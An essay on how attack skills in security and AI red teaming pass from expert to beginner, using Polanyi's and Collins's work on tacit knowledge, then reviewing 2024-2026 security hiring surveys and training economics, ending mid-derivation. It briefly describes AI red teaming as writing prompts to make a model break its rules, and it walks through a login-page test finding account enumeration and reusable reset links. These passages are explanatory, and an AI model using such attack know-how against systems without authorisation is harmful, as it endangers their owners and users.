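# How attack skills in AI and computer security are passed on when few employers hire beginners

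## What red teamers know and how such knowledge spreads

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing by having independent evaluators probe classified systems as an attacker might and identify what needed repair.

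Penetration testing is narrower than red teaming. A penetration tester looks for technical flaws in an agreed set of computers or applications and reports them. A red team usually works towards a goal, such as reaching a company's payroll records, and may get there by phoning an employee under a false name or walking in through an unlocked door. It also tests whether the defenders notice. The two jobs overlap a good deal, and the same people often do both.

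AI red teaming targets an AI model or a product built on one. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a typical exercise in which testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then write prompt after prompt to make it do that, changing strategy as they go. The term is loosely defined, and it is often unclear what counts as breaking a model. People who attended CSET's workshop on AI testing in December 2024 acknowledged that no best practices existed yet. Majumdar and colleagues complain that the practice has narrowed to finding flaws in single models, when red teaming began as a way of questioning a whole plan, including whether anyone should build the system.

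Red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness, as CSET points out, but it cannot guarantee that the system has none. A report that finds no weaknesses is therefore only as reliable as the testers are skilled. They need adversarial expertise, the judgement to guess where a system will fail, test the guess and recognise a real weakness. This expertise is hard to see in a finished report and shows more clearly in what a tester ignores.

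### Two testers and one login page

Suppose an online shop asks two people to examine its login page and gives each of them two test accounts. The page has boxes for an email address and a password, and a link for customers who have forgotten their password.

A novice testing a shop's login page starts with the input boxes, because the tutorials start there. The novice tries a list of odd inputs, copied from a training site and meant to confuse a badly written database query, and gets the same error forty times. A scanning tool then prints a long page of warnings, and the novice looks up every one because they can't tell which matter. During the morning, the novice also tries the forgotten-password link with a mistyped address and gets the reply "We can't find that account". The novice thinks the message is helpful and doesn't notice that an attacker could use it to find out which addresses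 have accounts. By late afternoon, the novice has found no way in through the boxes and reports that the login page is secure.

The expert spends ten minutes on the login boxes. Their layout and error message come from a login package that thousands of sites use and many people have already attacked, so two or three inputs are enough. The forgotten-password page has a different typeface and a copyright line that is four years old. Somebody at the shop probably wrote this page by hand, and probably nobody has looked at it since. The expert enters a test address, then an invented one, and gets two different replies, which means a stranger could find out who shops there. The flaw is minor, but it suggests that the author wasn't thinking about strangers and may have missed other things. The expert checks whether the reset links follow a predictable pattern, but five of them side by side look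 random, so the expert drops the idea. To see whether the links expire, the expert uses one to change the password and tries it again the next morning. It still works, so anyone who comes across an old reset email can take over the account.

Afterwards, anyone can write down the finding that a reset link should stop working after one use. It is much harder to write down why the expert moved on from the boxes so soon, thought a typeface was worth a second look, or gave one guess five minutes and waited overnight on another. The novice saw one of the same clues on the screen but mistook it for politeness.

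### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this sort of skill tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can use but cannot fully put into words. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (reissued in 2009) that "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, argued from everyday examples. People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. Cyclists stay upright without knowing the rule they follow. Polanyi gave the rule as a formula, in which a rider corrects a lean of angle α at speed v by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, but memorizing it does not enable anyone to ride. He also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the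 shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify those syllables.

Polanyi's explanation distinguishes two kinds of awareness. Someone feeling their way with a stick in the dark first notices the jerks against their palm. With practice, they stop attending to the jerks and feel the far end of the stick touching things. Polanyi called awareness of the jerks subsidiary and awareness of the obstacle focal, and held that a skilled person relies on the first to attend to the second. Shifting attention back to the clues can ruin the performance, as when a pianist starts thinking about their fingers. On this account, the expert looking at the login page uses the typeface as a clue that the page's author was careless, without focusing on the typeface itself. An interviewer who asks for a list of clues will therefore get an incomplete one, even though the expert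 answers in good faith.

Teaching is still possible. Medical students struggle for weeks to see true shapes in a lung X-ray, and a teacher can keep showing them cases. But Polanyi wrote that the pupil has to find the last step by his own effort, because the teacher could not tell him what it is. He described scientific intuition in similarly plain terms, as "a work-a-day skill for scientific guessing", which also describes a security tester's skill rather well.

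### Why some knowledge goes unsaid

Polanyi wrote about the individual knower, while Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, wanted to know how knowledge passes between people and came to think that the word "tacit" covered too much. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* separates three kinds by why nobody has spelled them out. Relational tacit knowledge is unstated because somebody is keeping it secret or does not realise that the other person needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals pick it up by living in it. The publisher's summary of Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) illustrates the last two with cycling, where balancing is somatic and riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge. Collins holds that people could in principle spell out all relational and somatic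 knowledge, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee".

Collins's cases come from laboratories and bakeries, but attack skill fits his categories fairly easily. A good deal of it is relational. The expert could have told the novice to leave the boxes alone but never thought to, testing firms keep methods to themselves, and contracts stop testers from discussing clients. Rather little is somatic, perhaps only the speed at which an experienced tester spots an odd line in server records. More is collective than it first appears. Whether two different error messages count as a flaw or a help to users depends on what security people currently regard as a flaw. Testers also get a sense from that community of where hurried programmers cut corners and when a permitted test is about to become an intrusion. Shared judgement matters even more in AI red teaming, where people still argue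 over what counts as breaking a model.

Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, calls relational knowledge an interloper among the kinds of tacit knowledge, because one person knows the thing explicitly, another doesn't know it, and neither holds it tacitly. That seems right as philosophy, but Collins keeps the category for a practical reason. Until someone states the missing thing, the learner has to spend time with the person who knows it, just as with the deeper kinds of tacit knowledge, and all the kinds feel alike to the people involved.

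### The laser that nobody built from a paper

Collins had first encountered the problem among physicists. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser, a gas laser that ran at higher pressure than anyone else had managed. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

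Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the laser design spread to Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, by asking each one for the names of others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications and searched for papers citing the original work, but found no others. He interviewed members of each laboratory and toured their equipment, and later interviewed at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser suited his question because it either worked or did not, which made success easy to judge.

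Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, somebody moved temporarily between laboratories. Go-betweens did not help, and Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

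Authors left some details out of their papers on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other gaps were unintentional. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found the machining impossible, but another in Britain filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Circuit diagrams could also mislead, as Collins recalled in *Physics Today*'s *Q&A*. The diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode but not that the connecting lead must be short, so a reader would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser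 would not fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode.

Often the source laboratory did not know what mattered either. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. A British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

Collins acknowledged that the case was unusually good at exposing unspoken knowledge because the field was new and experimental, and that someone might reinvent the laser without help. Looking back, he also classed much of what the builders had lacked as relational. Most of the missing facts could have been put into words, but the builders did not know what to ask, and the people who had the facts did not realize which ones to mention.

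His later study of sapphire suggests that persistence also matters. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature, while laboratories elsewhere could not get past about 5 × 10⁷. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) follows a Glasgow group as it closed the gap. Its members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. In June 1999, after another week of work together in Glasgow, they measured a Q above 10⁸.

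One thing the visitor passed on was a way of greasing the thread. A book by the Russian group said that a fatty film, such as pork fat, mattered where the thread touched the crystal, but it didn't say how much to use, and there are no words for the right amount. The visitor ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The leader of the Glasgow group thought that they had mostly learned patience. They used to work for a morning, get the same figure several times and feel inclined to accept it. The Russian would go on for days, changing each setting by a tiny amount, because he knew from earlier work that a better figure might be there. Collins therefore proposed that papers report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it still takes. Such contact was not strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999.

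In computer security, public write-ups of how someone found a flaw or solved a challenge tend to leave out the failed attempts. A beginner who does not know how many there were may find nothing in an afternoon and conclude that the system is secure.

### Small jobs at the edge of the work

If contact with practitioners helps this much, beginners need a reason to be around them. In *Situated Learning*, Lave and Wenger (1991) looked at how several trades provide one, and called the pattern legitimate peripheral participation. Newcomers join in a group's real work, starting with small, useful tasks and taking on more central ones as their skill grows.

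Between 1973 and 1978, Jean Lave observed an alley of 250 master tailors and apprentices in Monrovia, Liberia. The apprentices learned the steps of making each garment in reverse order, starting with attaching buttons and hemming cuffs, then sewing the pieces together, and only later cutting the cloth. By then they had handled many finished garments and could see why the pieces had the shapes they did. This order also limited the damage from mistakes, since a crooked button costs less than a ruined length of cloth. The apprenticeship took five years on average, and Lave reports in *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice* that at least 85% of those who started finished and went on working as tailors. There was little formal teaching. The masters mattered mostly as examples of what apprentices were becoming, and Lave suspected that apprentices learned much of what outsiders would credit to teachers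 from people only slightly ahead of them.

Lave and Wenger also use a case from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on a US Navy ship. Six people work out the ship's position when it enters harbour. A novice starts by reading the depth or taking bearings, then moves through the six jobs in the order the information travels, from instruments to chart. Everyone further along has done the beginner's job, which helps them catch a beginner's mistakes. The two chiefs Hutchins knew best preferred recruits with no schooling in the work, because such recruits had no bad habits to break.

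A red team has similar peripheral jobs, such as setting up the test accounts, repeating a colleague's finding to confirm it, drafting the report, and checking a month later that the repair holds. A beginner can do all of these usefully and, like the apprentice with the buttons, works with finished examples before having to produce one. Repeating the expert's overnight test of the reset link would probably have taught the novice more than trying forty odd inputs did.

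Lave and Wenger also warn that employers may use apprentices as cheap unskilled labour and keep them away from the skilled work, and they cite steel construction crews who hazed newcomers so roughly that learning suffered. Their ethnographic evidence describes closely how people learned in particular places, but it includes no comparison group that learned the same trade another way. Lave expressly declined to recommend that schools copy the tailors.

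### Can someone write the skill down?

Taber objects to Collins that if people can detect the cues that guide a judgement, someone could in principle identify those cues, write them down and program them into a machine. People in security have long done this. The day after the expert's discovery, a colleague can add "try an old reset link" to a checklist, and soon a scanner can try it on every site without any judgement. Majumdar and colleagues think that a large proportion of what people call AI red teaming could also be structured and automated. Collins accepts much of Taber's objection. He lists ways a difficult procedure becomes routine, including a "turnkey" method that packages the skill, and he thought sapphire measurement was already heading in that direction.

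Machine learning strengthens the objection, because nobody has to state the rule any more. *Borrowed expertise*, a 2026 Brookings commentary, cites a study of 5,000 customer service agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled agents by 34% but did very little for the most experienced. The researchers attributed this to the system capturing the best agents' tacit knowledge and spreading it to the rest. In 2000, Collins gave speaking one's native language in well-formed phrases as an example of an ability that passes only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models now produce well-formed phrases after learning from text in which hardly anyone set out the rules, which supports his later caution about what we can foresee.

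The oldest reply, from Polanyi, is that instructions work only for someone who can apply them. Someone who has memorised a driving manual still has to learn at the wheel what its words refer to. Henry, a doctor, makes the same point in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, a review of Collins, using a written procedure for diagnosing a rash. The procedure depends on a patient who thought the rash worth a visit, and a doctor who could tell it from a bruise or a burn and so chose the right procedure. (Henry's further doubt, that a machine could reliably identify a rash that changes shape and place, looks much weaker now that image software recognises many skin conditions.) The laser builders eventually had an unusually thorough article to work from, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. One American university laboratory that set out to follow it still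 began by telephoning its authors to check that the tolerances were correct.

Tools also fail without their users noticing. Brookings describes an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group used AI on a task it could not solve. Their performance fell by about 19 percentage points because they followed confident answers that they did not know enough to doubt. This experiment and the customer service study both used early language models, so neither figure measures the effect of current ones. It is still hard to tell which tasks a tool can't do, especially for people who have never done those tasks without one.

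The better reply for security concerns timing. Collins argues that as long as a science keeps developing, some experiments will be at a stage where nobody fully understands them, and people will pass on part of the skill without putting it into words. In security, an opponent drives the development. Once every scanner checks for a flaw, careful owners repair it, and an attacker has to look where the scanners do not. The written part of the skill therefore loses its value soonest. This argument requires only a lag between what the best people can do and what anyone has recorded or any machine has learned, so it holds even if all the knowledge can eventually be put into words. The lag may well be getting shorter.

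Even so, people do not necessarily need an expert to learn a tacit skill. They learn to balance on a bicycle by falling off and trying again. A login page gives feedback nearly as quickly, so a determined beginner might get a long way with practice alone. But clear feedback may not be enough, since the physicists who had only the papers to go on could also tell when their laser was not working, and they still failed to get one working.

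### The question and its two premises

The worry that the supply of new experts will dry up if employers hire mainly existing experts depends on two premises. The first is that people need an apprenticeship to gain adversarial expertise. Apprenticeship here means learning by doing useful work beside an expert, whether or not there is a formal scheme. The laser study supports this premise and the bicycle example does not, but neither is about security. The histories of people who learned to attack systems, including interviews with AI red teamers, are more relevant. The second premise is that beginners cannot get entry-level roles, meaning paid jobs open to people without previous paid experience in the field. Brookings cites evidence that companies adopting generative AI have sharply cut junior hiring while their senior ranks held steady, but that evidence covers many occupations, and security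 has its own hiring figures. Both premises have to hold, because if beginners can learn the skill alone, they may lose income and time to a shortage of entry-level roles but still become experts.

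## Security hiring from 2024 to 2026

Many people trying to get into security believe that it has almost no entry-level roles, and job adverts seem to support this. One set of figures comes from Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), produced with the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Google, Microsoft and the job site Indeed. The Consortium compared the number of security adverts in the G7 countries from October 2025 to March 2026 with the number in the same six months a year earlier. Adverts with a senior title rose by 65% and those with a junior title by 5.9%. Senior titles made up 6.7% of all security adverts and junior titles 0.7%.

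### What job titles leave out

Out of every 1,000 adverts, 67 had a senior title, 7 had a junior one and 926 had neither. An employer looking for a "security analyst" might take a graduate or might want eight years of experience, a problem Cisco acknowledges. The years of experience required would be a better guide, but only some employers state them, whereas every advert has a title, even if it is "partly a marketing choice".

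Counting only junior job titles can miss many jobs open to beginners. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack, have often been beginners. SOC analyst adverts made up 12% of the total over a year. Even if every junior title in the data belonged to a SOC analyst, about 94% of the adverts for that job would have no junior label.

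Security adverts as a whole grew by 9.5%. The shares of junior and senior titles imply that adverts with neither label, which are the majority, grew by between 5.5% and 7%, depending on which of the two years the shares describe. Junior-titled adverts therefore grew at roughly the same rate as unlabelled ones, while senior-titled adverts grew faster than both. Employers may want more experienced people, or they may be giving more senior titles to the same jobs.

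D3 Security (2026), which sells automation software to SOCs, classed 6% of SOC adverts as entry-level, in a sample of roughly 700, judging by its percentages. That is almost nine times the share found by counting junior titles, but still low for the part of security where beginners have usually started. It is probably the best evidence for the pessimists in the advert data.

It is unclear whether the market as a whole is growing or shrinking. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports a count by the recruitment company CyberSN, which found a steep fall in the United States during 2026, whereas the Consortium found growth across the G7. The Consortium's data stop in March, which may explain part of the difference. CyberSN also found an especially large drop in leadership posts, such as chief information security officer. A "senior engineer" does not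 hold that kind of post, so both counts could be right, but the disagreement makes it risky to rely heavily on either. Job adverts also miss beginners whom employers find through internships and apprenticeships.

### Whether employers hire beginners

When asked directly, most employers say they have beginners on their staff. ASIS International (2024) reports a survey by ISC2, a membership body that awards security certificates, in which more than 30% of participants had no entry-level colleagues on their team and about 15% had none with one to three years of experience.

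For *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), SANS Institute, which sells security training, asked security leaders and recruiters how long they took to fill posts at each level. Only 7% answered that they had not hired at entry level, while 23% had not hired an expert with 15 or more years of experience. This counts strongly against the idea that entry-level roles barely exist, though two details of the survey weaken the evidence. The question set no time limit, so an employer who last hired a beginner in 2019 could still report how long it took. SANS also counted anyone with up to two years of experience as entry-level.

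Only 4% of respondents told SANS that entry level was the hardest level to recruit for, and 63% usually filled such posts within three months. Employers find this convenient, but it probably means that applicants face long queues. Dan Houser, who chaired ISC2's board in 2024, wrote in 2025 that recruiters often saw more than 1,000 applications on the first day of a posting, many of them polished by AI and sent automatically. (Not everyone hires so fast. In a survey by ISACA (2025), another body that awards certificates, 38% of respondents said that an entry-level post took three to six months to fill.)

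Employers' requirements for entry-level candidates seem inconsistent. In December 2024, ISC2 (2025) surveyed 929 hiring managers in six countries. All of them already had entry- or junior-level staff, so the survey can't be used to estimate how common such jobs are. Nine in ten would consider a candidate whose only experience was in general IT, and almost as many would consider one with only an entry-level certificate. Yet 34% required entry-level candidates to hold the CISSP, an ISC2 certificate that takes five years of paid security work, and 38% required ISACA's CISA, which also takes five years.

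A post that really requires five years of experience is not an entry-level role. Some of these managers presumably list the certificate but interview people who don't have it. A beginner reading the advert can't know that and may not apply. Cloud security was the technical subject the managers most wanted candidates to know, but only 18% thought an entry-level employee could handle the work.

Much of the disagreement arises because security has long recruited people from other jobs. Of the 16,029 people in the field covered by ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), 56% had come from IT. Someone who moves from a help desk takes an entry-level role because they have no paid security experience, but they are not new to work. Among respondents in their twenties, only 38% had come through IT, while 23% had taken a security degree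 and 8% had come through an internship or apprenticeship, a route taken by 3% of respondents of all ages.

The route into security from other jobs may also be narrowing. Almost half of ISACA's respondents said most of their security staff had moved in from outside the field, but the share of enterprises that trained people for such a move fell from 41% to 29% in a year. That drop could affect the number of future experts more than any change in adverts with junior titles.

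Most security employers have hired beginners at some point and many still do, so the claim that the field has almost no entry-level roles is not literally true. However, these jobs attract a great many applicants, and employers often describe them as if they were not for beginners.

### Posts cut, posts never opened and posts made harder to get

An employer with less use for beginners can dismiss them, not open new junior positions, or keep the positions but require more of applicants. Surveys tend to group these together, even though a junior who is dismissed has at least had some practice, unlike someone who was never hired.

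The highest figure for cuts comes from Barracuda, which sells security products. *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 56% of Barracuda's respondents had seen workforce reductions linked to AI, divided evenly between entry-level and higher posts. Among the 200 Australian respondents, 45% reported an effect on entry-level jobs and 33% on senior ones. Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026) presents the 45% as firms that have replaced entry-level workers with AI. That goes further than the question on Barracuda's published chart, which was whether AI had affected security headcount at all.

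SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) found that only 16% of organisations reported that AI had reduced their headcount. But respondents were asked to pick up to three main effects of AI, so an employer who had cut a few posts could easily have picked other effects. Neither survey gives the number of jobs lost, so a company that cut one of its fifty posts counts the same as one that cut forty.

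SANS also asked which roles AI had affected. Security analysts ranked highest at 32%, ahead of threat intelligence analysts (26%), who study attackers' methods, and incident responders (22%), who deal with break-ins. In its text, SANS calls these figures reductions, but its chart heading is about changing tasks. According to SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026), SANS's leaders said the reductions could include hiring freezes and reshaped roles as well as layoffs, so the 32% can't be read as the share of employers who dismissed analysts.

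Hiring freezes are less visible than layoffs because nobody loses a job. In ISC2's 2025 workforce study, 39% of respondents reported a hiring freeze in their security team over the past year, compared with 24% who reported layoffs. Among respondents at organisations with at least 10,000 staff, 49% reported a freeze. Freezes affect experienced applicants too, but they usually have a job they can stay in.

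More direct evidence on beginners comes from *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (ISC2, 2026), a survey of security professionals who use AI at work. Of these, 56% thought AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions over the past year, 12% thought it had increased the need, and 19% saw little or no effect. A year earlier, 52% had expected such a reduction (ISC2, 2025). In the 2026 survey, 53% also believed that AI was creating new entry-level opportunities, so at least 9% of respondents must have seen both a reduced need and new opportunities. These could both be true if old beginner jobs are disappearing while different ones appear. However, the surveys recorded opinions about need and did not count vacancies.

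The evidence for rising requirements is firmer, because they appear in job adverts. The Consortium found that the share of G7 security adverts requiring AI skills doubled in a year, from 14.2% to 28.5%. D3 found hands-on AI or automation requirements in a quarter of SOC adverts, though two-thirds did not mention AI. In May 2026, Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders what they found hardest to get from entry-level candidates. The most common answer was experience with AI agents, at 49%, though beginners can practise with these at home. Technical depth followed at 48% and skills such as communication at 45%.

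*Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of people working in SOCs by Swimlane, which sells SOC automation. Nearly half expected entry-level jobs to become harder to get, either because employers would demand more or because there would be fewer chances to gain experience. Only a small share expected traditional roles simply to shrink.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Main result for beginners | What the sponsor sells |
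|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2, 2024, via ASIS International | Security professionals | Who is on your team? | Over 30% had no entry-level colleagues | Certificates |
| ISC2, December 2024 | 929 hiring managers with entry- or junior-level staff | What do you require of beginners? | 34% required a certificate that takes five years of experience | Certificates |
| ISC2, July–August 2025 | 16,029 people responsible for security at work | Which cutbacks has your organisation made? | 39% reported hiring freezes, 24% layoffs | Certificates |
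| SANS Institute, 2026 | 947 security leaders and recruiters | How long do posts take to fill? | 7% had not hired at entry level | Training and certificates |
| ISC2, May 2026 | 856 professionals who use AI at work | Has AI changed the need for entry-level posts? | 56% said it had reduced the need | Certificates |
| Barracuda, October 2026, via Pogorelec | 2,000 IT and security decision-makers in 16 countries | Has AI affected your security headcount? | 56% reported reductions, half of them at entry level | Security products |
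| Swimlane, October 2026, via Zorz | 500 SOC staff at organisations using AI | How will analysts' careers change? | Nearly half expected entry-level jobs to be harder to get | SOC automation |

ISC2 and SANS benefit if readers conclude that the field is short of skills and that a certificate is the way in, while Swimlane benefits if readers believe that software can do an analyst's routine work. Both kinds of sponsor report pressure on beginners despite these different interests, which makes the finding slightly more credible. None of them followed a group of applicants to see who got hired, though doing so would provide better evidence than another survey.

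### What junior analysts did all day

A junior SOC analyst worked through a queue of alerts. If an alert showed an accountant signing in from Portugal at three in the morning, for example, the analyst would look up the network address, check whether it belonged to the company's own remote-access service, read the logs for earlier sign-ins and perhaps find out that the accountant was on holiday in Lisbon. The analyst would then close the alert with a two-line explanation. Between alerts, the analyst might run a routine scan for computers that lacked an update or draft a weekly report. Security Magazine reports that when ISC2 asked hiring managers for the main tasks of entry-level staff, monitoring alerts ranked first. The rest of the top five were writing up procedures, scripting, responding to incidents and producing reports.

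Most of this work was dull, but it taught people what normal looks like. Zorz describes analysts handling the same fraudulent email dozens of times until they could tell when something was different. An analyst reviewing a fortieth odd sign-in might notice that the user went straight to the mailbox settings and began forwarding invoices to an outside address, which someone signing in from holiday would rarely do. The expert tester who noticed the odd typeface had likewise learned what was normal by seeing a great many ordinary pages.

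SOC work is defence, however, and leads to attack work only indirectly. According to SANS, the usual promotions lead through detection and incident response to threat hunting, the search for intruders that no alert has caught. Beginners also get some attack work. ISC2's hiring managers, when asked what they would say to people who think security has no true entry-level roles, mentioned penetration testing and malware analysis among the basic tasks a beginner could take on.

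AI now does much of the work in the alert queue. According to Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, AI agents are generally good at sorting alerts, pulling records from several tools, checking them against reports of known threats and following standard decision trees. Arctic Wolf, a company that monitors clients' systems, claims that its agents resolve 60% of investigations without human involvement, that people working alone handle 2%, and that people and AI share the rest, according to Information Age. Other SOCs have integrated AI less fully. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) found that 79% use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

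In ISC2's 2026 survey, 63% of respondents spent more time checking AI output than a year before, and 89% said AI recommendations had led to wrong outcomes at their organisation. Checking requires knowledge that analysts used to gain by working the queue, since they can't judge an agent's reading of network traffic unless they can read the traffic themselves. Cisco likewise says that AI first automates the work through which analysts learned judgment.

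There is little evidence so far that beginners are learning less, although the argument that they are is a good one. SANS calls its own version an "emerging hypothesis". In Swimlane's survey, only about a quarter of respondents felt that AI had held back their security skills. They were about as happy in their work as those who felt that AI had helped them learn (91% against 92%), so a manager who asks only about morale won't find out who feels held back. More than nine in ten respondents were confident that they could catch a wrong recommendation, but the survey didn't test whether they could. Cisco also cites a 2025 experiment by Lira and colleagues, in which people who practised writing with AI put in less effort and still did better afterwards without it. That result may not apply to security analysts, because writers can see why a finished example is good, whereas an analyst who reads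 "closed, harmless" learns very little unless the reasoning comes with it.

### Posts in AI red teaming

Employers have begun to hire specifically for AI red teaming. In the SANS survey, 23% of respondents had created or filled a post for an AI red-team specialist, compared with 34% for a more general AI security specialist. Cisco found that 27% of security job adverts involving AI agents required AI red teaming skills.

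These figures show demand for the skill but not how much experience employers want. An employer may have filled a new post by giving a penetration tester another title, and an engineer hired through an advert that lists red teaming may spend one week a year on it. Hardly anyone has ten years of experience attacking language models, so employers have to accept other kinds of experience. A beginner's chances depend heavily on whether employers insist on paid security work or will consider a public record of successful attacks.

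When SANS asked how security employers check skills, 64% named certificates, 31% named contests and simulated networks, and 30% named online practice labs. Beginners without a job can enter contests and use practice labs, so employers who consider these can see some evidence of ability without asking for a work history. A certificate may still decide who gets an interview. SANS did not ask about AI red-team posts separately, so these figures only hint at how employers fill them.

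AI seems to have changed traditional attack jobs less than SOC jobs, at least in early 2026. Red teamers and penetration testers came last, at 15%, among the eight roles in the SANS chart of roles affected by AI, published in March. By August, Cisco was describing Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that its developer, Anthropic, says finds vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Red teamers and penetration testers may well rank higher in the next survey.

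### AI, budgets or interest rates

Security budgets tightened before most teams had AI tools. The share of ISC2's respondents who reported budget cuts rose from 30% in 2023 to 37% in 2024, and was 36% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, only 28% had fully brought AI security tools into their work. AI can therefore explain little of the early cuts, unless employers cut posts because they expected to have the tools later. A third of respondents in 2025 said their organisation lacked the money to staff its security team properly. Interest rates had also risen steeply in most rich countries in 2022 and 2023, and higher rates discourage spending that brings returns only years later, such as training beginners.

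AI is a more plausible explanation for what happened in 2026, but surveys are a poor way to test it. A manager who would have frozen hiring anyway can blame AI, which sounds better than a lack of money. Comparing companies that adopt AI with companies that don't would be more useful, since both face the same interest rates. Brookings cites a fall in junior hiring at adopters, which fits an AI explanation. But adopters may differ from other companies in other ways, such as having hired too many juniors in 2021.

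Wider figures suggest that young workers are under pressure but don't establish the cause. Cisco quotes research by the World Economic Forum and the accounting firm PwC, which found that more than one in three young workers worldwide are in occupations with medium to high exposure to AI. An occupation is exposed if AI could change its tasks, whether or not the jobs survive. PwC found separately that entry-level roles in the most exposed occupations were seven times as likely as those in the least exposed to require traditionally senior skills, such as leadership. This resembles the rising requirements in security job adverts.

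Results also vary by place. A survey by the Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source software and trains people in it, found that employers credited AI with a net increase in technical jobs, including entry-level ones. But its *2026 State of Tech Talent Europe Report* (2026) gives a net hiring effect of −3% for entry-level technical posts in Europe. Employers in both surveys can buy much the same AI tools, so local budgets and hiring costs probably explain some of the difference.

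If tight budgets and high interest rates caused most of the decline in junior security hiring, it should recover when budgets grow and rates fall. If AI caused most of it, employers may leave those posts closed even when they can afford to fill them.

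## Why employers may stop training beginners

Employers had a reason to avoid training beginners long before AI could do junior work. In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished specific training, which is useful only to the firm that provides it, from general training, which is useful to many firms. A company that teaches someone to run its own billing system gets its money back. If it teaches a general skill, a rival can hire the trained worker for a slightly higher wage without having paid for the training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives the example of Goldman Sachs, which has little reason to spend millions training analysts whom JPMorgan could then hire.

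Becker expected workers to pay for general training by accepting low wages while they learned. Beginners can do that only if they have savings or can borrow, and lenders are wary because they can't repossess a skill. Other economists have found cases in which firms can afford to pay for the training. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) mentions several, including markets where rivals can't tell how much training a worker has had and markets where workers find it hard to move.

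### Skills that any rival can use

Neither exception helps much in security, because testers can easily take attack skills to another employer. Thousands of sites run the login package that the expert tester recognised at the online shop, and testers at different firms use many of the same tools. An insurance claims handler, by contrast, may spend years learning one company's policies and forms.

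Rival employers can also see attack skill more easily than most skills, because testers publish write-ups, place in contests and receive public credit for flaws they report. Some of what testers can do stays hidden because client work is confidential, and someone on an in-house red team learns a good deal about one company's network that is of no use elsewhere. But a tester who leaves may not need another employer. Many companies run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules, so a half-trained tester could quit and immediately start looking for flaws that earn a payment.

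### Paying for lessons with work

Firms do train people in portable skills, so some of them must find it worthwhile. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, worked out that a profit-seeking firm would teach slowly if its trainee had no money and could leave at any time. The trainee works for little pay and stays because the remaining lessons are worth more than leaving, and the firm keeps what the trainee produces.

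A little algebra gives the length of the training. Let a graduate of the training produce 1 unit of output a year, let r be the interest rate, and let training last T years. After t years, the trainee knows enough to produce x(t) a year. Someone who leaves at that point and works alone earns x(t) every year from then on, which is worth x(t)/r today. Someone who stays earns nothing beyond living costs until graduation and 1 a year afterwards. That is worth 1/r on graduation day, but graduation is still T − t years away, so its value today is only e^(−r(T−t))/r. (The number e is about 2.718 and appears in any calculation with continuous compound interest.)

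The trainee stays only if leaving is worth no more than finishing. The firm keeps the output, so it teaches as much as it can without tipping the balance, which makes the two values equal:

x(t) = e^(−r(T−t))

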